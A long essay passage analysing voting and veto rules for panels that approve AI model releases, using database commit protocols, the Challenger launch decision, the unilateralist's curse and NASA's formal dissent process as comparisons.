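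The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Both men had played a part in the disaster. Even if both accounts are true, NASA wouldn't have needed to give an order, because everyone at Thiokol knew that NASA paid for the boosters.

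The original objection also never reached the top. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they hadn't known about it. The launch director said he wouldn't have gone ahead at that temperature if he had known.

A database can't withdraw a no in this way, because it has already cancelled its part of the transaction. The case suggests that a release panel should give the veto to the person who understands the hazard. Thiokol's managers could override Boisjoly because the veto belonged to the company. The case also suggests that whoever makes the final decision should hear about every no, including those that reviewers later withdraw.

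### Uneven blame

During the break in the conference, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was still arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to have to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. His fear of blame favoured delay, which in this case was the right choice.

The same fear can make a reviewer too cautious. A false approval may lead to an inquiry that names the people responsible, but a false refusal rarely comes to light. Suppose society loses 100 times as much from a false approval as from a false refusal. A reviewer who cares only about society should refuse a model if the chance that it is unsafe is above 1 in 101. If fear of blame makes a false approval feel 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the reviewer will refuse at anything above 1 in 1,001. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of being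 unsafe would be worth releasing, but under unanimity one such reviewer is enough to block it.

Company employees may have the opposite bias, since a delay makes them lose money and their colleagues' goodwill immediately. Thiokol's managers faced similar incentives. Under a unanimity rule, mixing insiders and outsiders on a panel won't cancel out the two biases, because the most fearful member can still block any release unless the others pressure that member into giving way.

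### Should a lone objector give way?

Even sincere reviewers with no fear of blame will block too many releases if each follows their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, although it mainly discusses the reverse case, in which any member of a group can go ahead alone. For example, several scientists might each be able to publish a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each makes some error estimating the value of publication. The one with the highest estimate publishes, so the larger the group, the more likely somebody will publish when they shouldn't. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

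When any member can block, the member with the lowest estimate of an action's value decides, and the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. One of their examples is the Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. Another is the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes.

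In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If releasing an AI model has a true value of +1, each reviewer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release harmful. With five reviewers, the chance that at least one does so and blocks the release is about 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people to act alone, or block alone, less often. The simplest way to comply is to share evidence and try to agree. If that fails, a reviewer with a veto should work out what to believe by assuming that they are the most pessimistic member and that everyone else wants to go ahead. Carla reasoned in a similar way when she supposed that the other five reviewers had approved.

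The adjustment should be larger in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate it for a case where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates do. If two people could each go ahead alone, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. By symmetry, if each of four people can veto a release, each should do so only if their estimate is below −1, so mild doubts aren't enough to justify a veto.

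People who can't do this calculation could follow a simpler norm, such as holding or imagining a majority vote and going along with the result while keeping their own opinion. On a release panel, that would abolish the veto, because if each reviewer votes no only when they expect most of the others to agree, the unanimity rule works like majority rule.

One objection is that this advice may silence the only person who knows about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might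 have supported the leak. They also argue that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm in the past, because other pressures to conform may have more than offset it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, draws on their admission that the historical record may not favour conformity. This is a fair point against a general habit of deference, but most of that history involves people who acted alone, so it is less useful for judging people who stopped others from acting.

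The advice is sound when all the reviewers have similar evidence and the objector merely reads it more pessimistically, but not when the objector has seen something the others haven't. In the running example, with one submission in ten unsafe, four yes votes and an ordinary no leave odds of 461 to 1 that the model is safe. Suppose the objector has instead found a log entry that is 1,000 times more likely to appear if the model is unsafe. The odds fall to about 3.7 to 1, so the chance that the model is unsafe is more than one in five. The four approvals count for even less if those reviewers all relied on a report that left the entry out.

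The result of an imagined vote also depends on who is counted. Boisjoly's view lost among the four Thiokol managers who made the final decision, but by his account none of the engineers had said anything in favour of launching. To defer to the majority, he would first have had to decide which group to count, and the engineers were the ones who had studied the seals.

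## Deadlines, the vote counter and changes after the vote

Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, because NASA planned to launch the next morning. AI releases usually have a planned date too, so a review needs a rule for when a reviewer hasn't answered in time. In two-phase commit, the coordinator treats a missing vote as a no, which is safe because no participant has made its change permanent yet.

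### When a vote doesn't arrive

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes the opposite for AI. It is a blueprint for a federal law that would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI) would have to finish the evaluation by a legal deadline. If it failed to do so "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty". OpenAI still backed the blueprint six weeks later, when Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) said it laid out the essential elements of a federal framework.

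Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as the blueprint, objects that the requirement would bind least when the evaluator is most overloaded. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects the scarcity of experts to strain it more than computing costs. Khan suggests a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

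Under the blueprint, CAISI couldn't block a release even if it finished its evaluation on time. The developer would only have to wait for the evaluation, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI misses the deadline, there may be no findings to publish, so a developer that expects bad findings could gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Pausing the deadline whenever CAISI is waiting for the developer would remove that incentive.

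OpenAI would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that skipped the evaluation could lose its government customers.

How silence is counted matters more when reviewers have vetoes. Suppose that each member of the earlier panels of five misses the deadline 10% of the time, regardless of the model, and that every reviewer who answers must approve.

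| Treatment of a missing vote | False approval, all five can see the danger | False approval, only one can see it | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is ever late | 0.03% | 13% | 41% |
| Silence counts as a no | 0.02% | 7.7% | 65% |
| **Silence counts as a yes** | **0.17%** | **19%** | **38%** |

These figures probably make the last rule look better than it is, because a reviewer who finds something worrying is likely to need more time. If the only reviewer who can see the danger is late for half of the dangerous models, the 19% rises to 41%.

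There is still a good case for a deadline. Without one, an agency could stop a release indefinitely by never answering, and the developer would have no stated reasons to challenge. An official who disliked a company would find not answering easier than writing a refusal. If the model is safe, delay also keeps it from people who could use it.

People also disagree about how long the deadline should be. According to CIO Dive, a draft executive order would have given the US government up to 90 days with a model before release, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought this was too long. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days. The Brennan Center points out that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that fixes take time even if they agree.

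It is hard to tell what happens on day 31, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

The default also affects who will push for a properly funded evaluator. Developers lose money if silence blocks a release, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for more evaluators. If silence permits the release, the public bears the risk and may not know that the tests were unfinished. This favours treating silence as a no, at least for a short extension. An evaluator that needs the extension should have to name the unfinished test and set a new date. When the extension ends, a named official should have to answer yes or no in writing, so that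 a missed deadline does not decide the outcome.

### When the coordinator fails

A participant that has voted yes can't use a timeout in the same way. Suppose both banks have voted yes to Anna's transfer and the coordinator then crashes. Anna's bank can't cancel, because Ben's bank may already have received the instruction to commit. It can't pay out either, because the coordinator may have timed out waiting for a vote and aborted.

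Anna's bank can ask Ben's bank what it knows. If Ben's bank has heard the decision, it can pass it on, and if it hasn't voted yet, it can still cancel. But if Ben's bank has also voted yes and heard nothing, Anna's £200 stays on hold and both banks must wait until somebody repairs the coordinator, a situation engineers call blocking.

The Paper Trail's *Consensus Protocols* describes the worst case, in which the coordinator is also a participant. One crash then removes both the vote counter and one of the votes, so the remaining participants can't work out the result by comparing their votes. A developer that collects the approvals and also votes is in the same position.

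Blocking does less damage in a release review than in a database, because reviewers don't keep anyone's account locked while they wait, and they can call each other. The more likely problem is that the developer neither launches the model nor cancels the launch. Suppose the reviewers approve a model in March, the launch is delayed, and the developer relies on the March signatures to release it in September. No reviewer has vetoed the release, but by September they may know things they didn't know when they signed.

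### Three coordinators, and still every vote

Gray and Lamport solve the blocking problem with a protocol called Paxos Commit. It replaces the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, and it can still reach a decision if any F of them fail. To survive one failure, it needs three. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each participant sends its vote to several coordinators.
2. A vote is on record once a majority of the coordinators, F + 1 of them, have written it to durable storage.
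3. One coordinator acts as leader. It announces a commit if there is a yes on record from every participant.
4. If the leader fails, another coordinator takes over and consults any majority that is still working.

The new leader can recover a recorded vote because any two majorities share at least one machine. If the yes vote from Ben's bank is stored on machines 1 and 2 and machine 1 fails, a leader that reads machines 2 and 3 will find the vote on machine 2.

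Engineers had tried simpler repairs, in which another machine took over if the coordinator crashed. Gray and Lamport complain that a standard textbook doesn't explain what a participant should do if two machines act as coordinator. In Paxos Commit, numbered rounds prevent two leaders from recording different results.

Paxos Commit requires a majority only for storing the votes, and the transaction still needs a yes from every participant. If a participant doesn't respond, the leader can try to record a no for it, but can't record a yes that the participant never sent. A release panel could adopt the same rule and let the chair enter a no, but never a yes, for a reviewer who hasn't voted by the final deadline.

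The extra protection requires fairly few additional messages. When some of the processes share machines, Gray and Lamport count 17 messages for Paxos Commit with five participants and protection against one failure, compared with 12 for two-phase commit. When it tolerates no failures (F = 0), Paxos Commit has one coordinator and is essentially two-phase commit.

If each machine is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a single coordinator is unavailable 1% of the time, but two of three coordinators are down together only about 0.03% of the time. Extra coordinators don't make the participants more reliable, though. With five participants, at least one is down for about 4.9% of transactions, and those transactions still abort.

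Extra coordinators don't improve anyone's judgement either. A release panel could keep signed copies of each verdict at three organisations, which would protect the verdicts against a server failure or a lost email. But if a reviewer wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models, for example by misreading test results, the extra copies leave that rate at 20%.

### The developer as coordinator

In most current arrangements, the developer is the coordinator. It decides what to ask the reviewers and which evidence to send them, and it counts their votes.

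In a database, the coordinator always asks whether the participant can carry out its part, so the wording of the question is not a problem. The Paper Trail explains that participants can only accept or reject the coordinator's proposal, and would have to start their own round to vote on something else. A reviewer, however, might approve a model for business customers with monitoring switched on, but object to offering it to everyone. If the developer asks only whether the model is "ready for deployment", it may later treat a yes as approval of both.

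Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would write the safety report and decide what to redact. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, which wouldn't reveal whether the report was complete. Khan proposes specifying what the report must contain, appointing someone to rule on disputed redactions, and having the developer file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator.

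The coordinator may also control who gets to vote. In the transaction service that Gray and Lamport describe, participants join, the list closes, and a commit then needs a yes from everyone on it. Paxos Commit stores the list as carefully as the votes. A developer that could drop a reviewer after reading their draft refusal could easily get a unanimous vote, so a release panel should also close its list of members before anyone votes.

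Paxos Commit also gives the coordinator less discretion. In two-phase commit, the coordinator can abort on its own initiative, but the leader in Paxos Commit can only try to enter a no for a participant that hasn't decided. A release process could similarly have a clerk from outside the company send out the evidence and record the answers, while the developer kept its right not to release the model by voting as a participant.

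A government clerk wouldn't automatically be neutral. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This arrangement could also leave a developer with Gray and Lamport's problem of two coordinators, if CAISSI and the White House gave different answers.

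### Different stories for different reviewers

A crashed coordinator sends no messages, but a dishonest or malfunctioning one might tell Anna's bank to commit and Ben's bank to abort. Anna would then lose £200 that Ben never received, even though both banks had followed the protocol. Neither two-phase commit nor Paxos Commit protects against this, because both assume that a process may stop but never departs from the protocol.

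Three coordinators aren't enough if one of them may lie, since two majorities may have only the liar in common. The liar could tell one leader that Ben's bank voted yes and tell another that it didn't. The standard solution for F liars uses 3F + 1 machines and requires 2F + 1 of them to agree. Any two groups of that size share at least F + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest. For one liar, that means using four machines and requiring three to agree, so any two groups of three share at least two members.

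In a release review, a developer could tell the government that the auditor has approved the model, and tell the auditor that the government has. Each might then approve partly because it believes the other already did. Reviewers can also get inconsistent information without dishonesty. Suppose the auditor receives the safety report on Monday, the developer corrects a figure on Wednesday, and the government receives the new version on Thursday. The auditor and the government would then be voting on different evidence, perhaps without knowing it.

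The best protection against this is for the developer to send every reviewer the same evidence file. Reviewers can check that their files match by comparing fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if even one character changes. If some reviewers can't see a secret item, the developer should at least tell them in the file that the item exists and who has examined it.

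Reviewers can all receive an identical file and still have separate evidence, as advised earlier. They all get everything the developer supplies, and they add tests of their own.

To expose false reports about who approved, each reviewer could publish their own vote, the exact question they answered and the fingerprint of the file they used. Nobody would then have to trust the developer's count. Publishing votes early might expose reviewers to pressure, so the panel should publish them all at once, after the binding vote. Where secrecy rules prevent publication, reviewers could still send their votes directly to each other.

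These measures reveal inconsistencies, but not a falsehood the developer tells everyone. For example, if the developer leaves an incident out of the evidence file, all the fingerprints will still match.

### Second thoughts after a yes

A database participant can't take back a yes, because others may already have acted on it. That reason doesn't apply to a reviewer until the model is released, so reviewers should be able to withdraw a yes until then, provided they state in writing what new fact changed their minds. If a reviewer approves a model on Monday and learns on Tuesday that an important test was faulty, nobody gains from holding them to Monday's vote. If the developer has told customers to expect the model on Wednesday, a delay will be expensive, but it is still possible. Without the requirement to state a new fact, a reviewer could threaten a last-minute withdrawal to bargain for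 something else.

Reviewers can't judge whether new information affects an approval unless it is clear what they approved. A fingerprint of the weights identifies the model exactly, but a release also includes filters, monitoring, software tools and a set of intended users. Switching off a filter can make the system much more dangerous without changing the weights, so the approval should list all of these parts. OpenAI's blueprint similarly calls for evaluations of the safeguards and of the system in use, as well as the model's capabilities.

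Developers update hosted models often, so a full vote on every correction would be unworkable. The blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't set any. Whether an update crosses a threshold depends on which earlier version the developer compares it with. Suppose a model needs a new vote if its score on a hacking test rises by more than 5 points, and each of four updates adds 4 points. If the developer compares each update with the previous version, none of them needs a vote, even though the score rises by 16 points in total. If the developer uses the last version the panel approved, the second update needs a vote because the score has risen by 8 points.

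Aarne and Petrie deal with a similar problem in their proposal for AI chips that enforce agreed rules. The chips could prove remotely which version of the rules they were running and could refuse to return to an older one. But a state might publicly sign a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing device put a serial number or time on each approval, so that a state couldn't sign two conflicting ones. A release panel could number its approvals too, with each new one cancelling the last. Otherwise a developer with two approvals could rely on whichever had the looser conditions.

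### Approvals that expire

Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous after its release. People may find a way around its safeguards, or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the reviewers voted. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a discovery that would have changed the panel's decision. The chance that an approval is out of date is then about 14% after three months and 46% after a year.

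In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version of the chip rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. The first versions might last only one month, because people would still be finding bugs. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began changing so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. If release approvals also expired, reviewers would have to look again, and the developer could not use signatures from March to release a model in September.

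If approvals expire, a reviewer's silence becomes a problem again. If a hosted model has to shut down whenever a reviewer fails to renew an approval, a hospital that relies on the model could lose it because the reviewer is short of staff. As in the chip proposal, a panel could require unanimity for the original release but only a majority for a short extension.

If the majority refuses, the service needn't shut down immediately. Aarne and Petrie consider letting chips whose rules have expired fall back to basic, restrictive ones that still permit small computations. A hosted model could similarly go back to serving only a smaller group of trusted customers, or lose its most dangerous abilities, until the panel reached a decision.

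### Staged release and withdrawal

Expiry and staged release work only if the developer can still restrict the model. In a staged release, the developer offers a model first to a few trusted testers, then to more customers, and finally to the public. A separate decision comes before each stage, and each stage supplies evidence for the next.

A trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing a serious failure that one user in 10,000 would trigger, compared with about 95% for a trial with 30,000. Trusted testers also reveal little about deliberate misuse, because the developer chose them partly for being unlikely to attempt it.

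Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly a hosted model can be taken offline and restored. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 widely but tightly limited access to the more advanced Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity fears. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that within the week, on 12 June, the company took both offline, cutting off Americans as well, to comply with a US directive against foreign nationals using them.

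According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the next day. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the directive would not have removed copies already downloaded abroad.

The government may also have restricted a model at an earlier stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from later that month, says that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. It argues that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice. If so, the government already has something close to a veto, though the rules for using it were still secret in October.

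Publishing the weights removes most of these options:

| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the version | Outsiders need the developer's records or a technical proof | Anyone can check the published file, but users can alter their copies |
| Adding a safeguard | The developer can add it for all users | Users can keep the old copy or remove the safeguard |
| Noticing misuse | The developer can monitor use | The developer can't see what most users do |
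| Letting an approval expire | The service can close or shrink | Existing copies keep working |
| **Withdrawing the model** | **Possible, but past harm remains** | **Not possible once people have copies** |

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to report serious safety incidents. Khan points out that developers can't report incidents they can't observe, so the requirement would largely miss those involving models with published weights.

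The ability to withdraw a model also affects how strict the vote should be. On the earlier same-question panel, unanimity was better than a four-of-five rule only if a false approval was at least 461 times as bad as a false refusal. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 when the weights are published, so unanimity is better. If the developer instead hosts the same model and can withdraw it in time to prevent 80% of the harm from a false approval, the ratio falls to 200 and the four-of-five rule is better.

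A developer should hold a separate vote before publishing a model's weights, even if the model has already run as a service for months without trouble. Those months provide evidence about how people use the model with the developer's safeguards and monitoring in place. The reviewers would still have to judge what people could do with it after removing the safeguards, when nobody could recall the published weights.

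## Ways to check, limit or overrule a veto

In the running example, a panel that needs all five approvals blocks 41% of safe models, so there is good reason to want a way to overrule mistaken vetoes. But nobody knows at the time which vetoes are mistaken, so any procedure for overruling them will also overrule some correct ones.

### A veto over one hazard

A panel can limit each reviewer's veto to the hazard they were appointed to judge. This requires a list of hazards that names the reviewer responsible for each. Each reviewer still votes yes or no on the release, but a biology reviewer who objects to the hacking results can only comment on them.

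If half of the mistaken refusals come from reviewers who stray outside their field, limiting each veto to the reviewer's field cuts the chance that a reviewer wrongly refuses a safe model from 10% to 5%. The panel's false refusal rate then falls from 41% to 23%. On the split-question panel, false approvals rise from 13% to 16%, because fewer mistaken objections happen to stop a dangerous model.

The loss is greater if a reviewer can see a danger in another reviewer's field. In the earlier example, a second reviewer who could also spot the hacking danger cut wrong releases to about 3%. If that reviewer can only comment, the figure returns to 13% or more, unless the comment persuades the cybersecurity reviewer. The panel could at least require the cybersecurity reviewer to answer the comment in writing before voting.

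Limited vetoes also leave gaps. If a model turns out to be very good at manipulating users, and manipulation isn't on the list, nobody can block its release for that reason. One member could hold a veto over "anything else", but that would be nearly the unlimited veto the list was supposed to prevent.

### A no with a testable reason

A panel can also require anyone who votes no to name the claim they dispute and a test that could change their mind. "Nobody has attacked the safeguards for longer than a day" is a testable reason, because the developer can hire someone to attack them for a week. This rule lets the developer answer a veto, but it also blocks correct vetoes from reviewers who sense a problem they can't yet identify.

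If a veto required proof of danger, Roger Boisjoly's objection on the night before the Challenger launch might have failed, because he couldn't quantify the risk. But he could have named a test, such as chilling a joint to the forecast temperature and checking whether it sealed. The rule should therefore require anyone who vetoes a release to name a test rather than prove the danger, and the release should wait for the result.

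*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* has an even stricter rule, under which a veto needs a reason fixed in advance. Developers would know which reasons could block a release, but nobody could veto a release over a danger that the drafters hadn't foreseen.

Suppose requiring a reason stops half of the mistaken noes and a tenth of the correct ones. False refusals again fall from 41% to 23%, but false approvals on the split-question panel rise from 13% to 23%, because only one person there can see the danger.

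### A second review of the disputed point

A panel can check a veto instead of restricting it. For example, if exactly one of the five reviewers refuses, a new reviewer could assess the same hazard and decide whether to release the model. Two or more refusals would still block the release.

A safe model can get through in two ways:

- All five approve it, with probability 0.9^5, or 59.0%.
- Exactly one refuses, with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 32.8%, and the fresh reviewer approves it 90% of the time. This adds 29.5%.

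The panel therefore releases 88.6% of safe models, and the false refusal rate falls from 41% to about 11%.

Now take the split-question panel and a model with a hacking danger that only a cybersecurity reviewer can see. It can get through in three ways:

- All five approve it, with probability 0.2 × 0.9^4, or 13.1%.
- Only the cybersecurity reviewer refuses, with probability 0.8 × 0.9^4, or 52.5%, and the fresh cybersecurity reviewer misses the danger 20% of the time. This adds 10.5%.
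- The cybersecurity reviewer misses the danger and exactly one of the other four refuses by mistake, with probability 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3, or 5.8%. The fresh reviewer of that other hazard approves 90% of the time, which adds 5.2%.

The total is about 29%, up from 13%.

| Rule | False approval, all five can see the danger | False approval, only one can see it | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 13% | 41% |
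| **A fresh reviewer decides after a single no** | **0.16%** | **29%** | **11%** |
| The same, with a fresh reviewer who is never wrong | 0.03% | 19% | 8.1% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.67% | 71% | 8.1% |

If 100 of every 1,000 submissions are unsafe, second review on the split-question panel releases about 266 more safe models than plain unanimity, but also about 16 more unsafe ones. It is therefore better than plain unanimity only if a false approval is less than about 17 times as bad as a false refusal. Second review suits a same-question panel much better, because when all five reviewers can see the danger, that limit rises to about 2,100 times.

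A fresh reviewer who reads the objection knows where to look. If reading it cuts their chance of missing the hacking danger from 20% to 5%, the false approval rate on the split-question panel falls from 29% to 21%. Requiring a specific reason for a veto therefore makes a second review safer. The developer shouldn't choose the fresh reviewer, and there should be only one second review, or the developer could keep asking until someone approved.

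### Bench tests of three voting rules

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) tested a similar remedy in a simulation. The paper concerns organisations that apply the same published rule, such as a voltage limit for transistors in spacecraft, but hold private evidence that the rule is wrong for some of their own cases. They can propose changes to a shared neural network that encodes the rule. In pilot tests, the organisations voted on each proposal according to their own records, and at least one bad proposal passed under every voting rule.

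| Rule | What it let through | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must agree | A change that harmed one party, on the votes of the two it didn't affect | Only changes that two parties opposed |
| All must agree | A limit that broke as many cases as it fixed, and an exception that fitted a single reading | The correct change, in 32 of 200 simulated cases with noisy records |
| Any party can veto a change that worsens its own recorded cases | A false value that one party declared for its own exception | Harm that showed up in somebody's records |

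Under majority voting, two parties who wanted opposite corrections could each pass theirs in turn, so the shared rule swung back and forth. Under unanimity, when two parties' evidence conflicted, the only limit all three accepted fell in a gap in one party's records. That party voted yes because it had no data on the cases the change would break. A reviewer who approves a model because they never tested the dangerous ability makes the same mistake.

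No party vetoed the false value because it was still better than keeping the published rule and made nobody's recorded results worse. The party that misreported ended up with wrong decisions on 823,770 of its own inputs, or 0.65%, which no other party could see. Similarly, a developer could hide a serious fault and still pass a release review if the reviewers ask only whether the new model is safer than the one it replaces.

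Votes also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit at 37, when it was 38. A developer that can resubmit a model could learn a reviewer's hidden threshold in much the same way, and detailed reasons for each no would make this easier. O'Hare suggests limiting how many proposals can be submitted to the body that tests them, and having that body report a failure without revealing which items caused it. A release panel could likewise name the claim that failed but keep the test questions secret.

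The remedy was to let a veto stand only if a test house measured the disputed cases again and confirmed the objection. This resolved the conflicts and required the parties to disclose only one to 13 records. But the simulation used the true answer as the new measurement, so the remedy was bound to work, as O'Hare acknowledges. In the running example, the equivalent is to assume that a fresh reviewer is never wrong, which lowers false approvals on the split-question panel from 29% to 19%. A laboratory may come close to that when it measures a transistor again, but nobody can measure how a model will behave in public nearly as accurately.

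O'Hare concludes that a neutral body should test proposals on cases that no party chose, instead of having the parties vote. No such collection of cases exists yet for any application O'Hare knows of. O'Hare runs a company that is developing this alternative, and so has an interest in voting doing badly. The tests still illustrate how each rule can fail, but they can't show how often a release panel would fail in these ways.

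### An override with published reasons

A panel's refusal can also go to a higher body, such as a board or a minister, which can release the model anyway if it publishes its reasons. It receives the votes, the objection and the evidence. If it overrules the panel, the public learns who took responsibility and why. But the reviewer can't be sure that a veto will hold, and may put less work into the next one.

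An override helps only if the higher body can tell mistaken refusals from sound ones. If it overturned one refusal in ten at random, false refusals would fall only from 41% to 37%, while false approvals on the split-question panel would rise from 13% to 22%. Directors and ministers seldom know more about hacking than the cybersecurity reviewer, but they may be better placed to decide whether the benefits justify a risk that everyone estimates at 1 in 500. An override therefore seems reasonable for disputes about how much risk to accept, but much less so for disputes about what the model can do.

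The body should publish its reasons, including whether it rejects the reviewer's finding or accepts both the finding and the risk, and print the objector's own statement beside them. It can do this even if it has to withhold details that would help an attacker. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' objection in a private half-hour discussion, and the launch director never heard about it. The managers might have found this harder if they had been required to publish their reasons beside Boisjoly's statement.

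OpenAI's board can already reverse its leadership's decision to release a model, but the power to override a veto would turn a refusal into a release. A body that profits from the release shouldn't hold that power alone.

### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA has a procedure for taking technical disagreements to higher levels of management. Unlike a veto, a dissent leaves the original decision in place unless a more senior manager changes it. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), any person or organisation, regardless of seniority, can file a Formal Dissent against a decision already made. The dissenter needs a clear rationale and must believe that the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*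 (2018) quotes a broad reading of those interests that covers safety, the mission and the individual project.

Dissents go through NASA's technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical staff who report separately from the project. NASA set up this system after the investigation of the Columbia shuttle accident recommended an independent engineering authority. The two sides first agree on what the disagreement is. Each then describes the risks as it sees them and identifies specific points of dispute, and a manager decides.

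A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal level by level, up to the NASA Administrator. At Goddard Space Flight Center, an engineering dispute could pass through a branch head, a division chief, a directorate head, the centre's director, NASA's chief engineer and the associate administrator on the way. The centre's director can also send a case to headquarters by a faster route.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* require management to document its decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's record. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* adds that both sides must take part as the dispute moves to higher levels of management. The FAQs predate August 2020, when NASA updated and renamed the process (NASA, 2020).

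There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. Hyde and colleagues name three real dissents, one for each speaker at their seminar, but their slides don't give the outcomes. The most common problem, they say, is that a programme accepts a risk and people go on disagreeing, but nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution. In other cases, the threat of a dissent is enough to delay decisions. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) includes a decision to improve the process.

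NASA forbids retribution against dissenters, but people may still stay silent because they fear for their careers or expect to lose. An open letter from July 2025 offers little evidence of how well NASA's dissent process works. In the letter, more than 280 current and former employees declared their formal dissent from agency policies, according to the aviation magazine Flying, but this was a public protest about budgets and staffing rather than a technical dispute raised through management.

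For AI releases, the most useful part of NASA's process is the right to take an objection to the top of the agency. It would have let the Challenger engineers take their concern to the officials who never heard it. But none of the steps that Hyde and colleagues list suspends the original decision during an appeal. If a developer has already published a model's weights when the objector wins, the appeal comes too late to stop the release. A release panel that copied the process would need to add an automatic hold, perhaps of a week, during the first appeal.

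### Escalation as a third outcome

A panel can have a third possible result, escalation, for cases that are neither clear approvals nor clear refusals. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, the 2026 design for changes that AI agents propose to computer systems, combines it with a quorum and named veto holders. If $A$ evaluators approve and $R$ reject, the decision is

$$\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if a veto holder rejects or } R\geq r\\ \text{approve} & \text{if no veto holder rejects, } R<r \text{ and } A\geq k\\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

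Here $k$ is the number of approvals needed and $r$ is the number of rejections that blocks the change. Evaluators can also abstain.

With five reviewers, no veto holders, $k=5$ and $r=2$, a single no leads to escalation. On the split-question panel, this happens to 33% of safe models and 58% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 submissions, about 354 would go to the next body, and 58 of those would be unsafe. If that body approved all of them, the result would be the same as a four-of-five rule, and if it refused all of them, the same as unanimity. If it sent each one to a fresh reviewer, the result would be the same as the second review described above. The outcome therefore depends on which body receives the escalated cases and what happens if it doesn't answer.

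Escalation is still useful when every reviewer has a veto. If four reviewers vote yes and one abstains, the decision would go to the next body, which is a sensible way to handle a reviewer who honestly can't decide.

The prototype uses seven automated evaluators of five kinds, one of which passes cases to a human. Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and high-risk changes need four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the evaluators that check dependencies between systems and the one that consults a human can also veto a change. A release panel could likewise require approvals from reviewers who use different methods.

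In a simulation with 10,000 requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. The designers had planted faults of known types, and the paper presents the result as a check that the software enforces its rules, not that the rules are wise. The paper doesn't report how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests were also blocked or escalated, which a developer would want to know. The formula clearly specifies a voting rule, but there is no evidence yet that it would lead to good decisions about releasing models.

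### Committing without a final vote

More radically, some database protocols remove the veto altogether. In the one-phase commit protocols that Abdallah and colleagues analyse, the coordinator decides and the participants must carry out its decision. With the version they propose, Anna's transfer would take four messages and three forced writes, compared with eight and five under two-phase commit.

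This is safe only if the coordinator has ruled out every legitimate reason to vote no before it decides. Abdallah and colleagues list four assumptions, one for each standard property of a transaction:

1. Each participant acknowledges every operation, so no part of the work is unfinished.
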